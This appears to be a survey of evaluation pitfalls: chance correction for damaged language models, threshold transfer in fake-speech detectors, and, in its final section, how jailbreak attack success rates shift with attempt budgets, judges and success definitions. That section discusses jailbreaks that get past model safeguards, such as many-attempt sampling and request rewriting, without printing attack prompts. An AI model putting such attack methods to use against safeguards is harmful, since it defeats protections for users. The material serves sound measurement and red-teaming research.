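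The 16 tasks included adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and answering questions from published benchmarks such as MMLU. Each task had 300 test items and four answer formats. In the choosing format, the researchers take the candidate answer to which the model gives the highest probability, and the model writes nothing. In the other three, the model writes the answer alone, inside a template in JSON (a text format that programs read), or twice with a comma between.

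They then fitted a curve to the retained scores for each model and kind of damage:

retained score ≈ e^(−n × h)

The strength h depends only on the damage, while the fragility n is specific to each combination of task and format. If one task keeps 80% of its score at some strength, a task with twice the fragility keeps 0.8², or 64%.

Tasks failed in much the same order whatever the type of damage. The median correlation of task fragility was 0.90 between two kinds of random damage to the same model, and 0.875 between compression and random damage. Tasks tended to fail earlier when the intact model scored the right answer only slightly above the best wrong one. In the capitals task, the model lost rarer answers first.

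### Answer format as a source of difficulty

The answer format mattered at least as much as the task. The table shows each format's median fragility under random damage, relative to the choosing format, and how much of its score it would keep when choosing keeps 80%. The last two columns count an answer as right if it appears anywhere in the output, even if the output doesn't follow the template.

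| Format | Relative fragility | Score kept | Relative fragility, content only | Score kept, content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 1 | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| Bare answer | 1.5 | 72% | 1.45 | 72% |
| JSON template | 2.5 | 57% | 1.64 | 69% |
| Answer written twice | 8 | 17% | 1.93 | 65% |

On the same task, the same damage can remove 20% of a model's score in one answer format and 83% in another. Most of that difference comes from failures to follow the template. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the format that requires writing the answer twice broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer. A benchmark with strict formatting would record this as a large loss of knowledge or reasoning. The fragility of this format remains unexplained. Before the main run, an intact Mistral-7B gave the right content in only 25% of simple additions when it had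 to write the answer twice, so the format can make a task harder even without damage.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on real questions in several languages in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested the same questions in three formats. The chance-corrected loss was 21% when the model wrote an answer unaided, 10% when the prompt also listed four candidates, and 5% when the researchers compared the model's probabilities for those four. Differences in starting accuracy cannot explain this gap, because the correction already adjusts for them.

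Of the questions that the intact model answered correctly both in writing and by multiple choice, the pruned model could answer about 27% only by multiple choice. Guessing explains little of this. A model that had completely lost those answers would guess wrong three times as often as right, but few questions were lost in both formats.

When the pruned model no longer wrote the correct answer, it could often still produce it if given several attempts. Wen and colleagues first had the model write its most probable next token at every step, and its accuracy fell from 46.9% before pruning to 37.8% after. They then drew ten varied answers per question. The share of questions with at least one correct answer hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. The smaller Qwen3 models did not follow the pattern, losing at least as much accuracy on multiple-choice questions as on written answers. Whether multiple-choice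 scores hide or reveal damage may therefore depend on the model.

Format does not explain all the damage to written answers either. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and asked it for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. They checked only whether the first token of the right answer was the most probable one, so the model did not have to write a long answer or follow a template. Removing some of the middle layers still lowered accuracy substantially, which suggests that the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic.

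### The audit of 20 studies

Wang and Bagci also went back to 20 published studies of damaged language models. For each comparison of tasks, they noted the answer format, scoring rule and chance level, and recomputed the losses where the reported numbers were sufficient. They could recompute 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of these, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format. Two rankings held up within one format.

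The supplement counts at least 12 headline conclusions that shrank, vanished or reversed across all 20 studies. Unlike the earlier total, this one includes conclusions that do not rank tasks, so it would be wrong to combine the two as 12 of 13. One study of 2-bit quantization, for example, reported that adding five worked examples to the prompt raised a model's MMLU score from 3.7% to 26.1%, but the higher score is only about what guessing would give. Another study's main result on safety shrank when Wang and Bagci compared like with like. They do not list the 12 conclusions, but nine rankings and three conclusions of other kinds would fit the study-by-study results.

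"Shrank, vanished or reversed" also covers very different outcomes:

| Damage in the original study | Published comparison | After correction or in the same format |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flips (single bits changed by hardware faults) | Code and a yes/no task lose the most, 5.0 and 4.2 points | Two-option tasks lose 12–24%, GSM8K 3.6% |
| 3-bit quantization | GSM8K loses more than MMLU | GSM8K still loses more, by 42% to 38%, 34% to 17% and 14% to 10% in three model sizes |
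| Layer pruning, Shrestha and colleagues | Written tasks keep 27–40 points less than multiple-choice tasks | The gap is 6–25 points |
| Layer removal | GSM8K falls from 50.0% to 10.6% while MMLU holds | MMLU also holds when the model writes out its reasoning |

After correction, the bit-flip ranking reversed, but in the quantization study GSM8K still lost more at every size, and twice as much at the middle size. The table supports the conclusion that guessing and answer format inflated many of the published differences and that some differences remain. This is more modest than Wang and Bagci's claim that most published disagreements "dissolve" under their rules. The audit also used values read from charts, with errors of up to three points, which could matter where a corrected gap is small.

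### Predictions that failed

Wang and Bagci registered their predictions and pass marks before running the analyses, and they report the failures. Four of these limit their main claims:

- Under GPTQ, the order of failure did not carry over from one model to another. The median correlation between models was 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for each of the two pruning methods.
- Long tasks did not keep their place in the order. They tested step-by-step mathematics, coding, instruction following and function calling (writing a command for another program) in four models, under noise and under Wanda. Only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model stayed in roughly the same position, short of the required 75%.
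- Choosing was not reliably more robust than writing a bare answer when they set k to zero for all written answers. It was more robust in five of eight models, and the prediction required seven.
- Their predictions of accuracy after compression had median errors of 11.0 to 11.8 points, above the limit of 10. Assuming that every ability declines equally gave errors of 20 points or more.

The third failure shows how much the result can depend on k. Many of the bare answers in this study are option letters, so a model can guess them. Suppose damage lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% when the model chooses among four options, and from 80% to 45% when it writes the letter. With k at 25% for both formats, the model keeps 45% of its accuracy above k when choosing and 36% when writing. If k is zero for writing, that 36% becomes 56%, and writing seems more robust than choosing. Setting k to 25% is reasonable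 as long as the damaged model still writes one of the letters. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models mostly gave fluent answers in the requested form, which supports their original choice of k.

Other predictions also failed, including three attempts to explain the effect of format from the intact model's confidence. Wang and Bagci limit their claims to short answers, but GSM8K usually requires several steps of written reasoning, so a question behind much of the audit remains open. In their tests, GSM8K became more fragile under Wanda than under noise in three of the four models. Correcting for chance makes a comparison of GSM8K with MMLU fairer, but the shared order of failure does not establish where GSM8K belongs in that order.

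### Matching conditions by equal loss

Comparing the order of failure across models also means choosing how much to damage each one, because the same setting can affect models very differently. When von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights with the milder version of Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B kept 25% of its GSM8K accuracy and Qwen-2.5-7B kept 87%. Qwen had hardly begun to fail, so its results show little about what it would lose first.

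Wang and Bagci instead match conditions by overall loss. For most kinds of damage, they adjust the strength separately for each model until its average chance-corrected score on a set of calibration questions falls to preset levels, from 95% down to 8%. They can then compare tasks when, for example, each model has lost half its overall ability. The next table shows two imaginary systems at that point, on only two tasks.

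| | Weights removed | Score kept, addition | Score kept, capitals | Average kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System N | 40% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| System P | 65% | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Both systems lose addition before capitals, and the comparison is fair in the sense that neither is more damaged overall. But the averages are equal because of the matching, so they cannot show which system is more robust. The difference in robustness appears in the column for weights removed, where P withstood much more pruning than N before losing half its ability. Like the averages, the fitted fragilities don't show this difference, because Wang and Bagci rescale them to the same average for each model and kind of damage. If one model were twice as fragile as another on every task, the two would have identical fragilities after rescaling.

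What "fails first" also depends on which tasks are in the average. If N and P each keep 50% overall, whichever keeps more of one task must keep less of another. Wang and Bagci leave out tasks on which the intact model scores too close to chance, so the average can cover different tasks for different models.

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) matched degraded images by how much accuracy the model lost on them. They wanted to find how deep inside each of seven models they could replace the values computed from a degraded image with those from the clean one and still recover the right answer. For each model, benchmark and type of degradation, they tried severities 5 to 8 on 200 questions and chose the lowest that reduced accuracy by at least 15 points. If none did, they used the strongest and marked it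 as falling short of that threshold. They also dropped groups of questions on which the model did no better than chance with clean images.

On the full set of questions, 47 of the 57 combinations met their test for a match. The test is loose, since it accepts any drop statistically compatible with 15 points or more. A measured drop of 12 points with a standard error of 2 would pass, and so would a drop of 28 points. This looseness may matter little here, because they found no sign that the depth at which repair stopped working depended on the size of the drop within the range they tested. For each model and benchmark, that depth also varied by less than 1.5 layers between blur, noise and low light.

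Their target is in raw points, so the share of the above-chance score it removes varies between benchmarks. From a starting accuracy of 80%, a drop of 15 points removes 27% of the above-chance score on the four-option questions of MMBench, but 50% on the two-option questions of GQA. Matching on the chance-corrected score would avoid this. As with N and P, readers cannot use the matched results to rank the models by how well they withstand blur or noise, because each model received whatever severity would lower its accuracy by about 15 points. Readers would need the chosen severities, or results for all the models at one severity, to make that comparison.

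## Fake-speech detection: error rates that reset the threshold in each condition

A fake-speech detector is meant to tell recordings of real people from speech that a computer has generated or altered. It gives each recording a score, and recordings that score above a chosen *threshold* count as real. Moving the threshold changes which mistakes the detector makes, so a comparison between conditions depends on whether they use the same threshold.

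### From scores to error rates

*HISPASpoof* (2025), a dataset of Spanish speech, gives the standard definitions. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of fake recordings that the detector accepts as real, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of real recordings that it rejects as fake. Raising the threshold lowers false acceptances and raises false rejections. At some threshold the two rates are equal, and their shared value is the *equal error rate* (EER). The *half total error rate* (HTER) is the average of the two rates at whatever threshold the detector is using:

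HTER = (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate) ÷ 2

Researchers need labelled recordings to compute the equal error rate (EER), and they find a new threshold for every test set. The EER therefore measures how separable real and fake speech remain. To learn whether an existing threshold still works, researchers need *threshold transfer*, in which they fix the threshold on one labelled set of recordings and apply it unchanged to another.

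Suppose a detector's scores for real and fake speech each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2. The table shows the effects that three changes in condition would have.

| Condition | Average score, real | Average score, fake | EER | False rejections at 2 | False acceptances at 2 | HTER at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
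| All scores fall | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 0.02% | 15.4% |
| Classes move closer | 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Both | 1.5 | −0.5 | 15.9% | 69.1% | 0.6% | 34.9% |

When all scores fall by 1.5, the detector rejects almost a third of real speech, but its EER does not change. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would restore its original performance. When the classes move closer together instead, the HTER is about the same as after the shift, but no threshold can bring it below 15.9%. Of the two metrics, only the EER distinguishes a shift in scores from a loss of separability.

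### An EER of 11% with most real speech rejected

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested threshold transfer on SSL-AASIST, a widely used detector. Its developers had trained it on ASVspoof 2019, a benchmark of studio-quality speech. On 31,662 test recordings from that benchmark, the detector had an EER of 0.21% at a threshold of 4.97. Zhou and Wang then applied this threshold to In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from social networks.

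The EER on In-the-Wild was 11.18%, which suggests a weakened but usable detector. But with the threshold still at 4.97, the HTER was 39.49%, and the detector rejected 78.7% of real speech. Since HTER is the average of the false rejection and false acceptance rates, the false acceptance rate was about 0.3% (2 × 39.49 − 78.7 = 0.28). Of the 19,963 real and 11,816 fake recordings, the detector rejected about 15,700 real ones and accepted about 35 fakes.

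An EER of 11.18% means that some threshold would have given an HTER of 11.18%, so at least 28 of the 39 points come from the position of the threshold and at most 11 from lost separability.

The threshold rests on very little evidence, since an EER of 0.21% on 3,300 real recordings means about seven false rejections. Thresholds from 4.97 to 5.44 fit the original data about equally well. When Zhou and Wang used a threshold at the upper end of this range, the HTER on In-the-Wild rose only to 40.20%.

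They found a smaller gap on part of another benchmark, ASVspoof 2021 DF, where the EER was 7.92% and the HTER was 17.05%. Their audit covers only one detector, but *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025) reports a similar gap for a stronger one. Its EER on In-the-Wild was 3.19%, so the EER threshold would give 96.8% accuracy. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was 90.3%.

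### Seven attempted corrections

Zhou and Wang tried seven ways to repair the detector without labels from the new condition. These are the results on In-the-Wild:

| Correction | EER | False rejections | False acceptances | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.49% |
| Standardise all scores | 11.18% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 45.02% |
| Fit a boundary between the highest and lowest quarters of scores | 11.18% | 47.3% | 1.5% | 24.39% |
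| Align the average of the detector's internal features with the original data | 11.18% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 46.65% |
| Align the correlations between features as well | 11.09% | 87.2% | 0.2% | 43.69% |
| Compare each score with those of similar new recordings | 60.16% | 77.5% | 43.9% | 60.70% |
| Compare each score with those of similar real recordings from the original benchmark | 12.11% | 76.1% | 1.2% | 38.63% |
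| Update the network's normalisation statistics | 11.23% | 78.3% | 0.3% | 39.26% |

Three of the corrections leave the EER at exactly 11.18%. Zhou and Wang prove that they must, because each changes the scores without changing their order. If every score falls by 3, lowering the threshold by 3 gives the same decisions, so the same pairs of error rates are still possible. Any better EER reported from such a correction must come from a mistake or from using the test labels.

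Standardising the scores made the results worse because only a tenth of the original recordings are real speech, against 63% of In-the-Wild. A collection with more real speech has a higher average score, so matching the averages lowers the scores of its real speech. Comparing each recording with similar new ones failed because a fake's nearest neighbours are mostly other fakes, so the comparison removes the difference between fake and real.

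The best correction on In-the-Wild treats the top quarter of scores as real and the bottom quarter as fake, then fits a boundary between them. In ASVspoof 2021 DF, only 3.8% of recordings are real, so at least 85% of the top quarter must be fake. The corrected detector accepted every recording in that dataset, for an HTER of 50%. When Zhou and Wang ran the fitting to completion, the HTER was 17.4%, still no better than without the correction. The correction therefore works only if the user already knows roughly how common fakes are.

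### The case for each measure

EER is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has decided where to use them, because it does not require their scores to share a scale. In *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026), one model had almost the same EER after training on either of two datasets, but at thresholds of −1.38 and 1.45. EER also suits users who can label some recordings from the new condition and use them to reset the threshold.

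Other users must set the threshold in advance, so *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that tests detectors on 31 datasets, uses one threshold throughout and treats EER as a best case. Its main measure is accuracy, partly because EER is undefined for some of the datasets, which contain only real or only fake recordings. One detector's accuracy was above 90% on ASVspoof 2019 but only 8.7% on real speech replayed through loudspeakers.

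Lopez and colleagues point out that a detector can achieve high accuracy on a dataset with only one class simply by favouring that class. When a dataset has both classes, accuracy depends on the proportion of each. Zhou and Wang's detector got about half of In-the-Wild right, but with the same two error rates it would get 92% right if only a tenth of the recordings were real. HTER avoids this problem by weighting the classes equally.

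AUDDT's default threshold is a probability of 0.5, which may be a poor choice even before conditions change. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, used 0.5 with detectors trained on a newer benchmark, ASVspoof 5. On that benchmark's own test recordings, one detector had an EER of 3.60% but accepted 32.28% of fakes at that threshold. Another accepted only 17.29%, even though its EER was higher, at 4.36%. On ASVspoof 2019, the first detector had an EER of 7.84% and accepted 59.43% of fakes, the opposite kind of mistake from those in Zhou and Wang's audit. Without the 32.28% figure from ASVspoof 5, a reader might attribute all of those false acceptances to the change of dataset.

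A test with only fake speech cannot show whether a detector distinguishes fake speech from real speech or rejects both. In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) fixed one threshold for each of 11 detectors and applied it to fake speech in 66 languages. They decided against separate thresholds for each language, which would have required labelled speech in every one. One detector, nes2net, rejected 0.01% of the Catalan fakes and 99.80% of the Chechen ones. The Chechen result could mean that nes2net is excellent at spotting fake Chechen or that it rejects real Chechen too.

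*ASVspoof 5* (2024) reports a detection cost, which weights the two kinds of mistake, both at the best threshold for the test data and at a threshold fixed in advance. Adjusting a detector's scores using labelled recordings from the original benchmark can reduce the fixed-threshold cost. In *WeDefense* (2026), doing this with the development recordings lowered one detector's fixed-threshold cost on the test recordings from 0.417 to 0.224.

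### Speech that changes emotion

Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, used both measures to test whether a change of emotion within a recording affects detectors. They set each detector's threshold at the EER point for recordings with a steady emotion, then kept it for recordings in which the emotion changes. These are the results for XLS-R-SLS, one of their seven detectors, on two collections. A negative score shift means the detector scored the speech as more real.

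| | ESD (acted sentences) | OMG-Emotion (online videos) |
|---|---|---|
| EER, steady emotion | 28.7% | 35.9% |
| EER, changing emotion | 29.8% | 45.5% |
| Change in false acceptances | +6.8 points | +22.0 points |
| Change in false rejections | −3.7 points | −1.4 points |
| Score shift, fake speech | −0.85 | −2.64 |
| Score shift, real speech | −0.42 | −0.03 |

On ESD, the scores of both classes moved in the same direction. The detector accepted more fakes and rejected fewer real recordings, but its EER hardly changed, so most of the effect is a shift in scores. On OMG-Emotion, the scores of fake speech moved towards those of real speech, which stayed the same. The detector therefore separated the two classes less well, and a new threshold would help little.

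The ESD result is also better evidence about emotion, because the steady and changing versions have the same speaker and words. The OMG-Emotion versions come from different recordings, which may differ in other ways. On two other collections, most detectors had EERs above 50%, meaning they tended to score fakes as more realistic than real speech. A shift in such scores is weak evidence of how a working detector would respond.

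Resetting the threshold can also test whether a transferred threshold explains a gap in error rates. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) examines video detectors that wrongly flag real people more often when they are silent. The paper resets the threshold within each collection so that the detectors flag about 5% of all real clips. The gap between silent and speaking people did not disappear, so the transferred threshold could not fully explain it.

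### When lost separability means a harder task

A higher EER shows that one detector separates the classes less well, which may reflect a weakness in the detector rather than a harder task. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Harder or Different?* by retraining detectors on the new condition. They called the part of the EER increase that remained after retraining "hardness" and the part that retraining removed "difference".

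| Detector | New condition | Rise in EER | Hardness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | Clips cut to 0.25 seconds | 33.4 points | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| Whisper-based | Clips cut to 0.25 seconds | 25.1 points | 8.4 | 16.6 |
| wav2vec-based | In-the-Wild | 30.3 points | 0.1 | 30.2 |

Cutting the clips removes information, and most of RawNet2's loss remained after retraining. The Whisper-based detector recovered most of its loss, so RawNet2's result probably overstates how much harder the task became. For In-the-Wild, retraining removed nearly the whole gap, so the recordings did contain the information needed to detect the fakes. However, the retrained detector may have learned from the same speakers and fake-speech generators that appeared in its test. A user who encounters a new generator has no such examples to train on, and *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*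 (2026) describes unseen generation methods as the field's hardest problem.

Other studies also find that short clips are harder for detectors. In *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing detectors on clips of 0.5 to 2 seconds, with and without the compression and data loss that occur in phone and internet calls. All nine had a lower average EER on longer clips. For AASIST, the average fell from 5.88% at half a second to 0.99% at two seconds. This degradation had a less consistent effect. At two seconds, the worst degradation raised AASIST's EER from 0.90% to 1.54%, but at half a second its EER was higher on clean clips (8.15%) than on the most degraded ones (6.92%).

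Lopez and colleagues likewise found that EER generally falls as clips get longer and as estimated speech quality improves. The clip lengths used in training may explain part of this pattern. The detector in *RawTFNet* (2025) had an EER above 10% on clips under two seconds and about 5% on clips of two to four seconds, the length it was trained on, but did slightly worse on clips of four to eight seconds. All of these EERs use a separate threshold for each length or quality level, so a phone app that uses one threshold for every call could make more mistakes than they suggest.

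## Red teaming: when attack success rates can be compared

In *red teaming*, testers try to make an AI system do something it should refuse to do. With a language model, they usually ask for harmful material, often after altering the request with a *jailbreak*, an attack method meant to get past the model's safeguards. A person or program called the *judge* decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. The *attack success rate* is usually the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

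Researchers use attack success rates to argue that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. But a rate may also be low because the tester made few attempts or the judge was strict. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions lack support because the rates behind them measure different things.

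### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Suppose one attack succeeds on 65% of requests and another on 40%. Calling the first attack stronger is a claim about more than the requests tested, so each rate is used as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. To define that probability, researchers must specify what counts as success, which population of requests they care about, and what attackers may do, including how many attempts they get.

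Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires that comparing the two underlying probabilities would support the claim. *Measurement validity* requires that the observed rates estimate those probabilities accurately. They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial, where comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would be unfair however many patients took part.

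### One attempt or twenty

Suppose each attempt against System Q succeeds independently 2% of the time, whatever the request. A report on single attempts gives a success rate of 2%. A report that counts a request as a success if any of 20 attempts works gives

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 33%

System Q is the same in both reports, but the attacker's task is much easier in the second.

Readers cannot convert between the one-attempt and 20-attempt success rates unless they know how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose 5% of requests always succeed against System R and the rest never do. R's rate is then 5% whether each request is tried once or 20 times, so R looks less safe than Q in the first report and much safer in the second.

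Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a 2023 paper by Huang, Gupta and colleagues. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an existing one, GCG. The new method selected the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG had only one final response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The two published rates therefore don't show which attack is stronger.

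They then reran part of the experiment on Llama 2 models with 100 requests, collecting 49 responses to each request at every setting. For the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made responses more varied. At those settings, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more requests had at least a small chance of success, so repeated attempts could succeed on more of them.

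Unequal budgets can also make an attack look better than no attack. In 2024, Chu, Liu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 attempts for each but only one for the unaltered requests. On one Llama 2 model, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues allowed them 50 attempts, at a setting that gave more varied responses, they succeeded 83% of the time. The best attack's published rate was 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

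In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two jailbreak methods reversed when they changed how many responses each could use per request. Against Vicuna, rewriting succeeded on 64% of 50 requests with up to 25 responses each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with only one. When both could use at most five, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

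A rate based on many attempts is still useful, since a real attacker can try again. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) adds that the best version of an attack can fail on requests where other versions succeed. A developer who defends only against the best version may therefore leave the model vulnerable to the others.

### Whether the requests are harmful

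A high attack success rate means little if the system should have answered the requests anyway. The 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. For requests about political activities, Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign of weak safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in this category and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not.

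Test requests can also differ in difficulty between categories of harm. A system may comply more often with requests about adult content than with requests about crime because the adult-content requests in the test are milder. If both sets were representative samples of what users ask, the difference would describe how often each kind of failure happens in use, but it still wouldn't show that the system was inherently weaker in one area.

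### What counts as success

Many red-teaming papers never define a harmful response. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge.

To see how much this matters, they gave the same responses to eight automated judges. For one attack, the success rates against two Llama models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model:

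| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the researchers | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 looks safer according to the HarmBench classifier and less safe according to OpenAI Moderation, while the human labels show little difference. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. For example, OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation. Errors also contribute, since OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 32 Llama 3 refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. The human labels come from one person, so they are a reasonable standard but not a definitive one.

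The success rate also depends on the cutoff score for a successful attack. When a judge rated responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

### When an altered request becomes another task

An attack may change a request so much that the model does a different task. Suppose the original request is for a fake restaurant review, and the altered one leads the model to explain how fake reviews harm restaurants. The response is on topic and contains no refusal, but the attacker hasn't obtained a fake review. Counting it as a success would measure how willing the model is to discuss fake reviews.

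Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case in which one family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. These attacks ranked highest of eight under the first judge and lowest under the second. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request.

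A judge can guard against this by comparing the response with the original request, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, go further by first showing a language model only the response and having it work out what request that response would answer. The judge then checks whether this reconstruction matches the original better than several similar requests do.

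When the judge was asked an ordinary yes-or-no question, the measured success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%, depending on which language model did the judging. With reconstruction, it ranged from 36% to 48%. Part of the original spread may come from the attacks themselves, because Davis and colleagues ran them separately for each judge. Reconstruction also misses many real successes, because it could not recover the request from about 40% of the responses that people had labelled as substantive answers to it.

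Even when an attack gets a response to the right request, the response may be useless. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed a Llama model to refuse mathematics, then used attacks to make it answer. The model originally solved 93.9% of the school problems in GSM8K. Under one attack that substantially rewrote the questions, it lost 91% of that accuracy, so only about 8% of its answers were right. Other attacks with similar success rates reduced accuracy much less. The rewriting may have changed the problems or only distracted the model, but either way the success rate overstated what the attacker gained.

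In another test, they reworded mathematics problems to sound harmful and made matching versions about harmless subjects such as unicorns. They kept a problem only if the model could solve its harmless version, which suggests that the rewording left the mathematics intact. Two attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Keeping only solved problems can exaggerate such a drop, as with the flip rates for the Putnam problems.

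### Errors by the judge

Even with a clear definition of success, a judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × α) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The table adds the error rates that their figures imply.

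| | True success rate | Real successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System S | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System T | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

T appears less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses. Using the same judge for both systems does not prevent this, and neither does equal overall accuracy. Researchers can correct the rates if they know the judge's errors for each system:

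true rate = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

For T, this gives (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 50%. The calculation resembles the correction for guessing in multiple-choice tests, but it requires people to label a sample of responses from every system and attack.

False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 attempts each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar effect in real tests. In one comparison, an attack that relies on many attempts went from the highest success rate to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful.

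The same paper reports that four automated judges did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. This result probably understates how well they do on ordinary responses, because the researchers only labelled responses that another automated judge had already flagged. That excluded the obvious refusals, which are easier to judge.

### What a clean result says about rare failures

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a developer can conclude about a system's safety when no attack succeeds. If the system fails on a share p of requests, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ.

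AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 of them. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass all 520 tests 59.4% of the time. To reduce that chance below 5%, testers would need 2,995 requests. For a system that fails once in 100 requests, 299 would be enough.

If a test of 520 requests produces no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That could be reassuring for a minor harm but not for a catastrophic one.

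Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more data than setting an upper limit on the failure rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers would need about 3,679 requests for each version. With 520 each, the chance is only 22.6%.

These calculations assume independent tests, but many requests in a benchmark are variations on the same idea. If requests come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 of them carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Similarly, an expert who adapts each attempt to the last has run one trial, no matter how many messages they sent. The limit also applies only to the kind of requests tested, so finding no failures on AdvBench sets no limit on failures in ordinary use without evidence connecting the two.

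Kaur accepts the criticisms of success-rate comparisons but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. When failures are common, finding none in testing can be strong evidence. Suppose a developer thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. No failures in 520 tests would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would lower it only to about 44%.

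### The case for rough rankings

Developers have to choose which system to release and which attacks to defend against first, and they cannot wait for perfect measurements. They can reasonably reply that a rough ranking is enough for these decisions, and some rankings do hold up under different judges. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges found the same one of two attacks far more successful, by between 58 and 91 points. Averaging Nguyen and colleagues' published rates over their eight attacks also puts three models in the same order under every judge:

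| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Language model | 10% | 23% | 47% |

Vicuna's rank is fairly secure, but the classifier's three-point gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 is too small to rank those two models with much confidence. The rates also vary so much between judges that Vicuna's 28% in one paper and Llama 2's 45% in another would not show that Vicuna is safer.

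Fair comparisons of attack success rates use the same requests, attempt budget, judge and success criterion. Researchers can then compare two attacks on one system, two systems under one attack, or one system before and after a safety change. They can also pair the results by request. If the difference is small, they still need to check that the judge makes similar mistakes on both sides. An attack that adapts to each system follows the same procedure but gives each system different inputs, as with the adversarial audio in Speech Robust Bench.
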